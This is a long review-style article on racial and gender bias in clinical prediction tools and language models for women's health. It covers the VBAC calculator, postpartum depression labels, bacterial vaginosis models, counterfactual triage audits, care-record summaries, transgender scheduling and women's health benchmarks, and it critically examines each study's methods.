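The race term almost halved the patient's odds of success. A logistic regression works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and each yes-or-no item multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Her odds were 1.82 (64.5 to 35.5) without the race term and 0.93 (48.2 to 51.8) with it, so the term multiplied them by about 0.51.

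Halving the odds lowers the predicted chance most for patients in the middle of the range. A woman with a 90% chance would drop to about 82%, a loss of 8 percentage points, compared with 16 for the sample patient. Kimani puts the usual difference at 5 to 15 points.

The score was also most likely to affect a decision in the middle of the range. According to Foley (2025), the MFMU Network found that women who attempted labour with a score below 60% had twice the complications of women with similar scores who had a caesarean. That gave clinicians a reason to treat 60% as a threshold. Adding the race term moves the sample patient from above 60% to well below it.

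Race helped to predict the outcome in the developers' data, but what that difference meant is disputed. Kimani accepts that the developers intended to help with decisions rather than to discriminate. Vyas and colleagues, whose criticism led to the revision, argued that the correction could add to inequality if clinicians acted on the scores. They also pointed out that the developers had left out marital status and insurance, which had also been associated with success.

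The outcome label also partly records a clinical decision, because an attempt at vaginal birth counts as failed when staff decide to operate. If doctors at those hospitals decided to operate sooner on Black women, the model would have learned to predict a lower chance of success for them. The data cannot distinguish the effect of such decisions from that of differences in health.

Versions of the calculator in other countries already left out race. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* cites this as evidence that race and ethnicity were not needed. In 2021 the MFMU Network released a new version that drops race and ethnicity and adds medical history such as high blood pressure.

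The new calculator appears to predict at least as well as the old one. When researchers tried both on 225 patients who had attempted labour, the AUC was 0.71 for the old calculator and 0.74 for the new one. For the 83 Black and Hispanic patients, the average predicted chance of success rose from 60% to 69%, and 76% of them gave birth vaginally. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 65% to 85%. The old prediction was therefore too low for these patients, and the new one may be about right.

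According to the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* page, the current calculator still relies on data from births between 1999 and 2002, and obstetric practice and patients' health may have changed a good deal since. *Automating Racism* also criticizes the new version for treating every earlier caesarean as medically necessary. If Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary first caesareans, more of them will need a score, and removing race from the formula doesn't change that.

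### Postpartum depression and the problem of the label

The label is more doubtful for postpartum depression. *Preparing for the bedside* estimates that clinicians underdiagnose or undertreat over half of cases, so recorded diagnoses probably miss many of them.

Park, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, examined records of 573,634 women who gave birth between 2014 and 2018 and had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. After adjustment for other risk factors, White women's odds of a recorded diagnosis of postpartum depression were about twice those of Black women, and their odds of using mental health services after the birth were 1.37 times as high.

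The team trained models to predict each of these outcomes and measured bias in two ways. The first was the rate at which a model flagged Black women divided by the rate for White women, so 1 means equal rates. The second was the difference in sensitivity, where a negative number means the model missed a larger share of the Black women with the outcome than of the White women with it. They then tried several remedies, including removing race from the model and reweighing the training data. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* gives some of the figures for service use.

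| | Depression: ratio flagged | Depression: sensitivity gap | Service use: ratio flagged | Service use: sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.31 | −19 points | 0.45 | −11 points |
| Race removed | 0.61 | −5 points | 0.63 | −4 points |
| Reweighed | 0.79 | +2 points | 0.85 | −2 points |

Removing race helped less than reweighing, probably because other items in a record contain much of the same information. Past prescriptions for mental health drugs are a likely example. If Black women got fewer prescriptions for the same symptoms, a model that relied on prescriptions would still underestimate their risk.

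Reweighing makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose that 15 of 50 White women and 5 of 50 Black women have a recorded diagnosis of depression. If diagnosis were unrelated to race, there would be 10 in each group. Reweighing therefore counts each diagnosed Black woman twice and each diagnosed White woman as two-thirds of a record. It also adjusts the weights of the undiagnosed women so that each group still totals 50. The model then trains on data in which the two groups have the same rate of diagnosed depression.

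But women with unrecorded depression still count as healthy in both the training and test data, so if the model flags one of them, it counts as a false alarm. The 2-point sensitivity gap after reweighing means that the model was about equally good at finding Black and White women who already had a diagnosis.

In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) changed the label instead, using the depression questionnaire results of 19,430 patients as the outcome to predict. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, gives the questionnaire to all patients after a live birth, so a result does not depend on whether a doctor suspected depression.

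The pattern reversed, with patients from racial and ethnic minorities having roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of a positive result that non-Hispanic White patients had. Models trained on these results flagged minority patients at a rate 24 percentage points higher, and their false-negative rate was 18 points lower for minority patients. The Los Angeles patients differ from women on Medicaid across the country, so the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Still, the difference in population alone seems unlikely to explain why White women had more depression by one measure and less by the other.

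The team then tried reweighing on the new labels. This nearly equalised the groups, leaving minority patients with a false-negative rate 2 points higher than White patients. Reweighing had favoured minority patients when the labels undercounted them, but it worked against them with the new labels, which did not. Whether the result was an improvement is debatable. Judged by the questionnaire, the original models had been missing many more White women, but Wong and colleagues warn that reweighing may restore a bias against minority patients, who are already less likely to get screening and follow-up.

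These models were also weak. Their average AUC was between 0.60 and 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the choice between them largely determines which patients get wrong predictions. Earlier models scored as high as 0.93, but many of them were predicting recorded diagnoses or used previous screening results. Part of their advantage may be that diagnoses are easier to predict than depression itself. A history of treatment is a good predictor of who will be diagnosed, even if it is less useful for predicting who will become depressed.

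The choice of measure can also affect whether a model is judged biased. In Chicago, Huang and colleagues also used questionnaire results and concluded that their model was biased against Black and Latina women because its AUC was lower for them. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model might have missed fewer cases among these women but raised more false alarms, which would also lower the AUC. For an underdiagnosed condition, the false-negative rate seems the better measure, although false alarms also do harm.

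*Development and external validation of an explainable XGBoost model* acknowledges that its model, built in China, predicts reported symptoms rather than confirmed depression because it relied on a questionnaire without clinical interviews. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that low-income Black women in US cities report milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. If so, even the labels in their study undercount Black women's depression.

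### When use of care stands in for illness

Outside maternity care, Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of fault in commercial software that recommended patients for preventive care. According to *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, the software had learned to predict healthcare costs, and it gave White patients higher risk scores than Black patients. Costs are a poor measure of illness when some patients have more trouble getting care, and the bias shrank when the researchers used the number of active chronic conditions as the outcome instead.

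The second outcome that Park and colleagues studied, use of mental health services, shows this problem most clearly. A woman who needed help but could not get an appointment is counted as not needing it. Even a model that predicted this outcome perfectly would direct extra attention to patients who were already receiving care.

Rebalancing is therefore appropriate when a group is underrepresented in the data but its labels are accurate, as with the X-rays. If the labels are wrong, recruiting more women from the overlooked group gives the model more examples of the same error. Researchers then need an outcome measure that does not depend on who received care, such as the blood results in the anaemia study described earlier or a questionnaire that everyone fills in. Collecting this data usually costs more than downloading existing records, which may be why so many models rely on diagnoses.

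A label can fail to measure the intended outcome for reasons other than access to care. Some models estimate how cancer treatment will affect a young woman's fertility, to help her decide whether to freeze eggs beforehand. Chiu, Chuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Prognostication in Female Oncofertility Counseling* that these models often predict whether her periods will stop rather than whether she will be able to have a child. Some women's periods return later, and other women lose ovarian function after an apparent recovery. A model could therefore predict absent periods equally well for every group and still mislead patients about their chances of having a child.

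### Bacterial vaginosis: very few cases in each group

Bacterial vaginosis is a common condition in which other bacteria displace the lactobacilli that usually dominate the vagina. It raises the risk of premature labour and of some infections, and many women who have it notice no symptoms. In *Ethnic disparity in diagnosing asymptomatic bacterial vaginosis using machine learning*, Celeste, Ming and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could detect it from the bacterial DNA and acidity of samples from 394 women without symptoms.

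They trained four types of model and compared the results by ethnicity. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Group | With the condition | Without it | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 87 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Black | 42 | 62 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 32 | 65 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| Asian | 13 | 83 | 0.65 to 0.87 |

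The models missed the condition most often in Asian and Hispanic women and produced the most false positives for Hispanic and Black women. Celeste and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models perform unequally across ethnic groups.

That conclusion rests on very few cases. One more missed case among the 13 Asian women with the condition would lower the sensitivity for that group by nearly 8 percentage points. Even if a model had found all ten of the White women with the condition, its true sensitivity for White women could be as low as 69%. The ranking also depends on the measure used. By average precision, which the gestational diabetes study used, the models did best on Black women. The poor results for Asian women are worth studying in a larger sample, but these data can't establish how big the gap is or why it exists.

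Training a separate model for each ethnic group did not help much. Balanced accuracy fell for all four groups, presumably because each model had about a quarter of the data. Average precision rose for Black and White women and fell for the other two groups.

Using data from one group to improve predictions for another was more promising. The team had 251 measurements per woman and tried to select the most informative ones. For Asian women, the best balanced accuracy in this test, 0.89, came from measurements chosen using data from Black women. The 42 cases among Black women made it easier to tell which bacteria mattered. But the team tried many combinations, so one good result could be luck.

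The label may also be at fault here. The team counted a woman as having the condition if her Nugent score was 7 or more. A technician assigns this score from the shapes of bacteria under a microscope. According to *Machine learning and Voronoi-based decision boundaries for Bacterial vaginosis*, researchers validated the score mostly on European women. Women of African descent tend to have a more varied mix of vaginal bacteria, even when healthy.

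Some healthy Black women might therefore score as if they had the condition. A model that reproduced those scores would look accurate for Black women while recommending antibiotics they did not need. Recruiting a larger and better-balanced group, as Celeste and colleagues recommend, would reduce the uncertainty about Asian and White women. To show whether the score means the same thing in every group, researchers would also have to follow women from different groups with the same score and see who develops complications.

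### From past records to actual care

All of these tests ran models on records of past patients. No clinician acted on the predictions, so the tests measure how often a model is wrong, not how its predictions affect patients. A worried doctor might still diagnose a woman whose liver disease a model missed, and a woman correctly flagged for depression might wait months for an appointment or never get one.

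Research on pregnancy models has the same limitation. *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* (Bashir, Salad and colleagues, 2026) reviews models for conditions such as preeclampsia, premature birth and gestational diabetes. It describes most of them as experimental, with little testing outside the populations that supplied the data, and notes that no prospective trials have measured their effect on care.

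The birth calculator is different because clinicians used the old version for more than ten years, and that use makes later records harder to interpret. The calculator's data cover only women who attempted labour. If a low score persuades a woman to schedule a caesarean, nobody finds out whether she could have given birth vaginally, and she is excluded from any later test of the calculator. The comparison of the two versions in 225 patients has the same gap.

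Foley reports that Black and Hispanic patients became less likely to have a vaginal birth after a caesarean as clinicians adopted the old calculator. That fits the critics' argument, but hospital policies and patients' health could also have affected the trend. The calculator's influence must also have varied from place to place. *Automating Racism* followed pregnant women as they encountered the calculator in their own care, and most of its data came from two sites in Northern California, neither of which used a cut-off score. The study also enrolled few Black or Indigenous women.

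If low scores did steer women towards surgery, some may have been harmed as a result. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that severe complications were more common after planned repeat caesareans than after vaginal births among Black and Latina patients, while the rates were similar among White patients. This comparison does not quite match the choice a pregnant woman faces, because an attempt at vaginal birth may end in a caesarean. Black patients whose repeat caesarean was unplanned had the highest estimated risk of any group in the study. A fairer estimate of the harm caused by discouraging scores would compare planned caesareans with all attempts at labour, including those that ended in surgery.

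## Language models given the same patient with a different gender

Studies of past records compare women with men who also differ in many other ways, such as age, illness and the tests their doctors ordered. Researchers testing a language model can remove most of these differences by describing the same patient twice and changing only the gender. The two descriptions are called a counterfactual pair, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes.

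Developers have since released successors to nearly all the models in these studies, so how the researchers measured bias matters more than the exact percentages. The same data can look alarming or reassuring depending on what the researchers count.

### One worked pair

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) includes two patient descriptions based on a real visit to a Boston emergency department. The first is of Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, which she rates at 8. She is taking 46 breaths a minute, about three times the normal rate, but her pulse, temperature and oxygen level are unremarkable. The second is of DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with identical clinical details, including a blood pressure of 211 over 10, which is probably a typing error. The hospital's records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names associated with each patient's recorded race.

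The model rates each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, an American triage scale that runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). If it put Keisha at 3 and DeShawn at 2, the pair would count as a flip against the woman. Keisha's rating would be undertriage if her condition warranted a 2, but the model might instead have overrated DeShawn's urgency, and the flip alone would not show which.

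Suppose 12 of 100 pairs flip, and the model rates the woman as less urgent in eight and the man as less urgent in four. The flip rate is 12%, with two flips against women for each flip against men. The net shift against women is 4 percentage points (eight minus four). If the flips had split six and six, the flip rate would still be 12%, but the net shift would be zero.

When a patient's gender is changed, a language model's answer can change even without any bias, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely next word, but in practice the same question can still get different answers.

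Small changes in wording can also change a model's ratings. When Young and Matthews replaced each patient's name with another from the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, 9.9% of DeepSeek V3.1's ratings changed. Changing both the name and the gender changed only 12.0%. A flip rate may therefore mostly measure how unstable a model's answers are. Random changes should go against women and men about equally often, so an imbalance in their direction is better evidence of bias.

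### A model trained on nurses' decisions

The largest of the triage studies, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), was designed to examine bias in nurses' decisions rather than in AI products. The researchers reasoned that a model trained to copy nurses' triage decisions would also copy any bias in them. They trained the language model Mistral NeMo on half of the records from 144,888 visits to the adult emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021, and tested it on the other half. The model agreed with the nurses' recorded ratings about as well as human experts agree with each other in published studies.

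A second model rewrote each test record in the other gender. This is harder in French than in English because French adjectives and participles have to agree with the gender of the person they describe. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency doctor, checked 500 of the French rewrites and 250 from a parallel test on American records, and judged none a failure.

In Bordeaux, the rating changed in 8.4% of pairs. The model rated the female version as less urgent slightly more often than the male one, a net shift of 1.1 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.9 to 1.3). In the American records, 28.2% of pairs changed and the net shift against women was 2.2 points.

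In Bordeaux, the average shift between the two versions was very small, about a hundredth of a level on the five-level scale. If the same shift applied to all emergency visits in France, women would receive about 110,000 extra lower ratings each year, but Guerra-Adames and colleagues warn against giving that figure much weight. They call the result a documentation-level effect, meaning that it describes what a model does with written records, whereas a nurse also sees how ill the patient looks. Finding out whether nurses undertriage women would require clinicians to rate the same notes without knowing the patient's gender.

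Some evidence suggests that the bias came from the hospital's records. The team built a smaller model trained only on Bordeaux data, with no general text. It showed nearly the same bias on one of two measures and a weaker one on the other. The shift also appeared mainly among patients triaged by female nurses and was close to zero among those triaged by male nurses. An arbitrary fault in the model would be unlikely to depend on who did the triage. But male nurses had seen only about a fifth of the patients, so the estimates for their patients are less precise.

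It is harder to tell whether the shift is unjustified. Men with the same symptoms as women may more often be seriously ill. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that such differences cannot explain their result, because both versions of a pair contain the same clinical facts. This is only partly convincing, because a model could learn from patient records that chest pain is more often dangerous in men, and so rate the male version as more urgent. Researchers would need to know what happened to the patients afterwards to judge whether this made the ratings more accurate.

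In a side experiment, the team removed the sex field and changed only the wording of the notes. The model then tended to rate patients as more urgent whichever way the gender was changed, by a net 10.3 points for men rewritten as women and 12.3 points for women rewritten as men. Something other than gender must have raised the ratings, perhaps the rewriting itself or the missing field. An effect like this largely cancels out when researchers swap gender in both directions, as this team did. Researchers who only rewrote men as women could have mistaken it for a large bias in women's favour.

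### Five general-purpose models

Young and Matthews tested five models that had no special training in triage. They used 9,346 pairs from the same Boston hospital that supplied the American records for the Bordeaux team, so the two sets of American results are not from separate populations. The last column of the table shows the net shift, calculated from the other two.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net shift |
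|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points against women |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points against women |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points against women |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5 points against men |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8 points against men |

Young and Matthews decided before the test to treat a flip rate below 5% as random variation. All five models exceeded 5%, but only DeepSeek and Gemini shifted clearly against women. About 765 of DeepSeek's flips went against women and 356 against men, a difference far too large to be chance. The imbalances for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be chance.

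Young and Matthews describe Nemotron's bias against men as small, which is true relative to its very large number of flips. In percentage points, though, this bias is about the same size as Gemini's bias against women. A ratio can make an unstable model look fairer than it is, because random flips pull the ratio towards 1.

They also describe the bias in their models as much larger than the bias the Bordeaux team found, but this compares ratios with a percentage. Measured by net shift, Gemini's bias falls between the Bordeaux and American results, and DeepSeek's is about double the American one. This comparison is also rough, because Young and Matthews chose their cases to give a more even spread of complaints and urgency levels than in a real emergency department.

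The bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 of DeepSeek's flips went against women and 10 against men, and Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. Gemini's bias also rose with age, from no clear bias against women under 45 to about two flips against women for each flip against men at 65 and over. Studies of heart attack deaths, by contrast, have found that younger women fare worst compared with men of their own age, though deaths are not closely comparable with flips. Still, an audit that tested only younger women because they seem to fare worst in human care would have missed Gemini's bias.

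Young and Matthews then compared the ratings with what happened to the patients. Among those DeepSeek put at level 2, 58% of the women and 57% of the men were hospitalized, and the gap was no more than 1.3 points at any level. If DeepSeek had badly underrated women, the women at each level should have been sicker than the men. But a net shift of 4 points would barely change these averages, and Young and Matthews point out that an audit that checked only this kind of calibration would not have detected DeepSeek's bias.

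All five models were also weak at triage for both women and men, matching the nurse's rating exactly in 35 to 44% of cases. Nurses rated 16.8% of the patients level 1, the most urgent, while Gemini rated 1.6% level 1. A hospital that chose a model only because it treated women and men alike could still get one that missed emergencies in both.

### Hiding gender from the model

An obvious remedy is to leave gender out of the description, which Young and Matthews did by removing the line with the patient's name, age and gender and making the pronouns neutral. They also tried telling the model to ignore demographics and asking it to reason step by step. The table gives the flip rate for each version, with the number of flips against women per flip against men in brackets.

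| Model | Usual prompt | Name, age and gender removed | Told to ignore demographics | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% (2.15) | 11.9% (1.00) | 11.3% (2.12) | 57.5% (1.35) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% (1.34) | 0.5% (1.22) | 11.7% (1.10) | 11.6% (1.00) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% (1.11) | 4.8% (0.99) | 38.1% (0.80) | 46.9% (0.86) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% (0.92) | 13.5% (0.93) | 34.3% (1.05) | 46.9% (1.04) |
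| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% (0.92) | 63.5% (0.99) | 48.9% (0.96) | 63.9% (0.90) |

Young and Matthews conclude that removing demographics had mixed effects, because the flip rate fell for two models, barely changed for DeepSeek and rose for the other two. But once the name, age and gender are removed, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical. If so, any remaining flips are random inconsistency, and Nemotron must have given different ratings to the same text nearly two-thirds of the time.

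A separate test supports this reading for Gemini. Young and Matthews gave it 499 descriptions twice, and two ratings (0.4%) changed, close to the 0.5% in the table. They ran this test through a different hosting service from the main experiment and did not repeat it with the other four models.

The remaining flips also undermine the 5% threshold. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron had flip rates well above 5% on apparently identical text, so a rate above 5% is not evidence that a model is responding to gender. The comparison is imperfect, because a model may be less consistent when it has less information. But when the demographics were removed, DeepSeek's flip rate hardly changed, while its bias against women disappeared.

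That disappearance is unsurprising, since a model cannot favour one of two identical descriptions. Other details may still reveal the patient's gender, which is a harder problem. For example, a prescription for the contraceptive pill would appear in both versions of a pair, so comparing them cannot show whether the model used it to infer that the patient was a woman.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing real women with real men. They removed gender from the American records and retrained their model. The original model rated men as more urgent than women by an average of 0.033 of a level. After retraining, the gap was 0.0005, which is compatible with no difference, and agreement with the nurses' ratings did not fall. The model therefore did not recreate the gap from other clues to gender in the records, at least in this dataset. The team did not repeat the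 experiment on the French records.

Removing demographics made the general-purpose models less accurate. The share of ratings that matched the nurse's fell by about 1 percentage point for Gemini, 5 for DeepSeek and 8 for Nemotron. Age is useful in triage, so removing it may explain much of the drop.

Young and Matthews also tried removing the name and gender but keeping the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, compared with 1.00 when age was missing too, and they conclude that age carried part of the bias. This is doubtful because the two ratios measure different things. They got the 1.25 by comparing each altered description with the original, and the 1.00 by comparing two altered descriptions with each other.

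Hiding gender can also remove information that a clinician needs. Heart attack tests use different cutoffs for women and men, and a young woman with abdominal pain may be pregnant. Including the relevant facts in the record, such as whether the patient could be pregnant, would preserve some of this information.

A model may also assume a sex when the description gives none. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 cases written so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. The cases did not mention sex, and the models had to choose male or female. GPT-4o mini chose female 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose male about 63% of the time. All four models labelled the patient female in every psychiatry answer and male in every cardiology answer.

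Those uniform results come from 50 cases across 44 specialties, so most specialties can have had only one or two cases, which each model answered ten times. When the models could decline to choose a sex, GPT-4o mini always declined, and the others declined in 58 to 84% of answers. The experiment shows that the models associate some illnesses with one sex, but not that they implicitly assign a sex when nobody asks for one.

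### Instructions to be fair and to reason

Telling a model to ignore demographics is easier than editing every record, but it worked badly in Young and Matthews's test. DeepSeek's bias hardly changed, while Gemini's became small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano became much less stable, and its flips now went more often against men, with a net shift of 4.2 points, about as large as DeepSeek's original shift against women. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction may draw a model's attention to the details it is supposed to ignore.

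Step-by-step reasoning did no better. The prompt asked the model to identify the main complaint, check the vital signs, consider what resources the patient would need and then choose a level. All five models agreed less with the nurses than before, and the flip rate rose sharply in four. DeepSeek's net shift against women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, because it now flipped in more than half of all pairs.

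Gemini's unchanged flip rate is not reassuring either, because it rated 93% of patients at level 1. Young and Matthews believe that the models treated each risk factor they listed as a reason to raise the urgency. That may be right, but a jump from 1.6% to 93% is strange enough to suggest a technical fault. The prompt used numbered steps, and the answers had a length limit. If the limit cut off some answers before the final rating, software extracting the rating could have picked up the "1" from the first step.

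None of the five models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering. The results are a good reason to test a prompt before using it in a hospital, but they do not show that reasoning in general makes triage less fair.

### Summaries of care records

A model can also affect care by changing what a professional reads, even if it doesn't rate anyone. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran the experiment described earlier, in which Google's Gemma softened its descriptions of women's problems and Meta's Llama 3 did not. The experiment used 617 records of older people's care needs from a London council. Rickman had four models summarise the male and female versions of each record at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

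Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health and 8% more related to mental health in the men's summaries than in the women's. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often to describe a medical history. The women's summaries more often described the document instead of the person, for example by opening by saying that the text described Mrs Smith's needs. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, where the woman's referred to "health complications".

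These differences arose mainly because Gemma left out details about women, not because it invented illnesses for men. Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases across all four models where a term appeared in a summary but not in the original record. Eleven of these were in women's summaries.

Rickman used the models' default settings, so the summaries would have varied somewhat between runs even without a change of gender. However, random variation is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because Llama 3's summaries also varied at random but showed no significant differences between women and men on any measure. Gemma's bias also appeared again when Rickman repeated the experiment on about 400 artificial records.

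Word counts can miss a difference that would matter to one person. BART, an older model from Meta, added a sentence to one woman's summary about her making unwise care decisions, but the man's summary had no such sentence. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, a social worker reading that woman's summary might have formed a worse opinion of her judgement.

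Councils allocate care according to need, so Rickman argues that women could receive less care if their needs are described more softly. This is plausible, but no social worker in the study used the summaries to make a decision. Staff also normally assess people in person, which might correct a misleading first impression. The contrast between the two newer models, both small versions released in 2024, shows that a council could choose a summarising tool without this measured bias.

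### Lists of possible diagnoses

Tsintsiper and colleagues also gave the models male and female versions of their 50 cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. They ran each version ten times and merged the answers into one list, keeping the diagnoses that typically ranked highest. At the middle temperature setting, the female and male lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

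Despite these percentages, the lists usually overlapped a good deal. Two lists of five that differ by one diagnosis name six diagnoses between them and share four, an overlap of 0.67. The average overlap was 0.66 for GPT-4o mini and between 0.73 and 0.78 for the other three models.

Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that the models' diagnostic reasoning depends on the patient's sex. Their design does not establish this, because they do not report comparing two lists for the same sex. Two sets of ten runs about the same woman would probably also produce somewhat different lists. Merging ten answers reduces this variation but does not remove it, especially for the fourth and fifth diagnoses, where several candidates may be almost equally likely.

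When the team raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model selects words, from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between GPT-4o mini's female and male lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50. This suggests that random variation was substantial, because temperature doesn't change what the model has learned about women and men. The lists still differed somewhat at the lowest setting, but that setting also allows some randomness.

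The team could check this with its existing answers by splitting the ten female runs into two groups of five, making a list from each, and seeing how often the lists differ. If they differed about as often as a list from five female runs differs from a list from five male runs, the patient's sex would have had little effect. Clinicians would also need to judge which differences mattered. Swapping two unlikely diagnoses at the bottom of a list is less serious than replacing a blood clot in the lung with a panic attack for women only.

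### Cisgender and transgender patients in the same queue

The studies above all treated gender as either male or female, and none tested trans or non-binary patients. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, asked seven models to act as appointment schedulers choosing between a cisgender and a transgender patient. Each of the 100 invented patients had a name, an age, a sex assigned at birth and a gender identity. For each of eight services, each model was given 100 pairs of patients and chose who went first. It was given every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever patient was listed first.

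The two patients in each pair had different names and could have different ages, so the pairs are not strict counterfactuals. However, the cisgender and transgender patients had similar average ages, so age should not have favoured either group overall.

Most of the models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast ultrasound, transvaginal ultrasound and mastectomy. Only Grok 3 mini showed no significant preference. For HIV care, tests for sexually transmitted infections and mental health care, the OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients. Results in Spanish were similar. But when the researchers asked the models directly whether they would put one patient ahead of the other because of gender identity, all seven answered no.

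Some models also gave reasons for their choices. GPT-4o put a cisgender woman ahead of a trans man for gynaecology on the grounds that she matched the clinic's typical patient. Llama 3 put a cisgender woman first for a transvaginal ultrasound, and part of its stated reason was that hormones or surgery might have lowered the trans man's risk of disease. Hirsch and colleagues note that international guidelines recommend cancer screening for trans people who still have the relevant organs. Both patients were already waiting for the scan, so it was irrelevant that most people who need one are cisgender women. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its choice.

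The task probably makes the bias look larger than it would be in a clinic. The models had no medical information and had to choose one patient rather than call the two equal, so even a very slight preference could decide every pair. The results are better evidence of which patients a model favours than of how many people would wait longer.

Hirsch and colleagues therefore repeated the test with symptoms. A doctor classified symptoms for each service as high or low urgency, and both patients in a pair received symptoms of the same urgency. The preferences weakened but did not disappear. This is a fairer test of a real scheduling tool, which would normally have some clinical information, although the models still had to choose between equally urgent patients. Asking the models for an explanation also narrowed the gap in gynaecology for several of them, but in mental health care it increased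 the preference for trans patients.

The models favoured trans patients for mental health care without evidence that these patients were in greater distress, though this preference might seem harmless or even helpful to people who often struggle to get treatment. A tool that associates trans people with mental illness and infection, and cisgender women with gynaecology, could also send a trans man with pelvic pain to the wrong service. The study did not test referrals, and determining whether trans patients wait longer for care would require health records.

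### Patients who cannot be swapped

The scheduling study includes gynaecology because trans men and cisgender women can both need it. Studies that swap women and men have to exclude most gynaecology cases. Young and Matthews removed 4,577 obstetric visits before choosing their cases, because the records would have been implausible for a man. Another 22 cases, involving complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems, passed this filter but had to remain without a gender-swapped version.

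Rickman removed records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed records that contained words connected with the womb or the prostate, whether in the patient's medical history or current complaint. A woman with a broken wrist could have been excluded because her notes mentioned an earlier hysterectomy. The women who remained may have been unusual in having no gynaecological history on file.

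The triage results cover chest pain, injuries and breathing problems, but not bleeding in early pregnancy or a severe headache shortly before birth. A model could rate women and men equally in all 9,346 of Young and Matthews's pairs and still miss an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. Researchers could write pairs in which a pregnant woman becomes a pregnant trans man, or change her age or ethnicity instead. Such pairs would show whether a model treats pregnant patients consistently. But the flip rate would also be zero if the model gave all of them the same bad advice, so someone who knows the right answer would need to check the advice too.

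## Chatbots graded by clinicians on women's health questions

Researchers usually test whether a chatbot gives good medical advice by building a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that they put to several models. Two benchmarks with similar names cover women's health. Clinicians and other specialists wrote the questions for the Women's Health Benchmark and judged the first answers. For WHBench, clinicians wrote reference answers and a language model graded the responses.

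### The Women's Health Benchmark

For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues recruited six physicians, five pharmacists, five researchers and a nurse practitioner from the United States and Europe. Over six weeks, these 17 experts wrote 345 questions about situations in which symptoms or treatment might differ for women. Some questions were written from a patient's point of view, some were written from a clinician's, and others were about research evidence.

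One of 13 models, picked at random, answered each question. The expert, who did not know which model had answered, looked for errors, unsafe or outdated advice, and dangerous omissions. To reject an answer, the expert had to explain what was wrong and, where possible, cite a source.

The published results count 249 of the 345 first answers (72.2%) as correct and 96 (27.8%) as wrong. The experts had submitted 143 answers as faulty, but an internal review dropped 47 of them, for example because the question was a duplicate or the error seemed too minor to cause harm. The totals suggest that these 47 were then counted as correct. If so, the experts found no fault with 202 of the 345 answers (59%).

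One rejected answer concerned an emergency room patient with heart failure and fluid in the lungs. The question was which ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug, to give and at what dose. The question did not mention pregnancy, but it included two heart tones on a Doppler scan, the second presumably from a fetus. The model recommended 1.25 milligrams of enalaprilat and listed pregnancy among several reasons for caution, but it did not identify this patient as pregnant. ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus, and a clinician asking this question would probably have overlooked the pregnancy and could have followed the advice.

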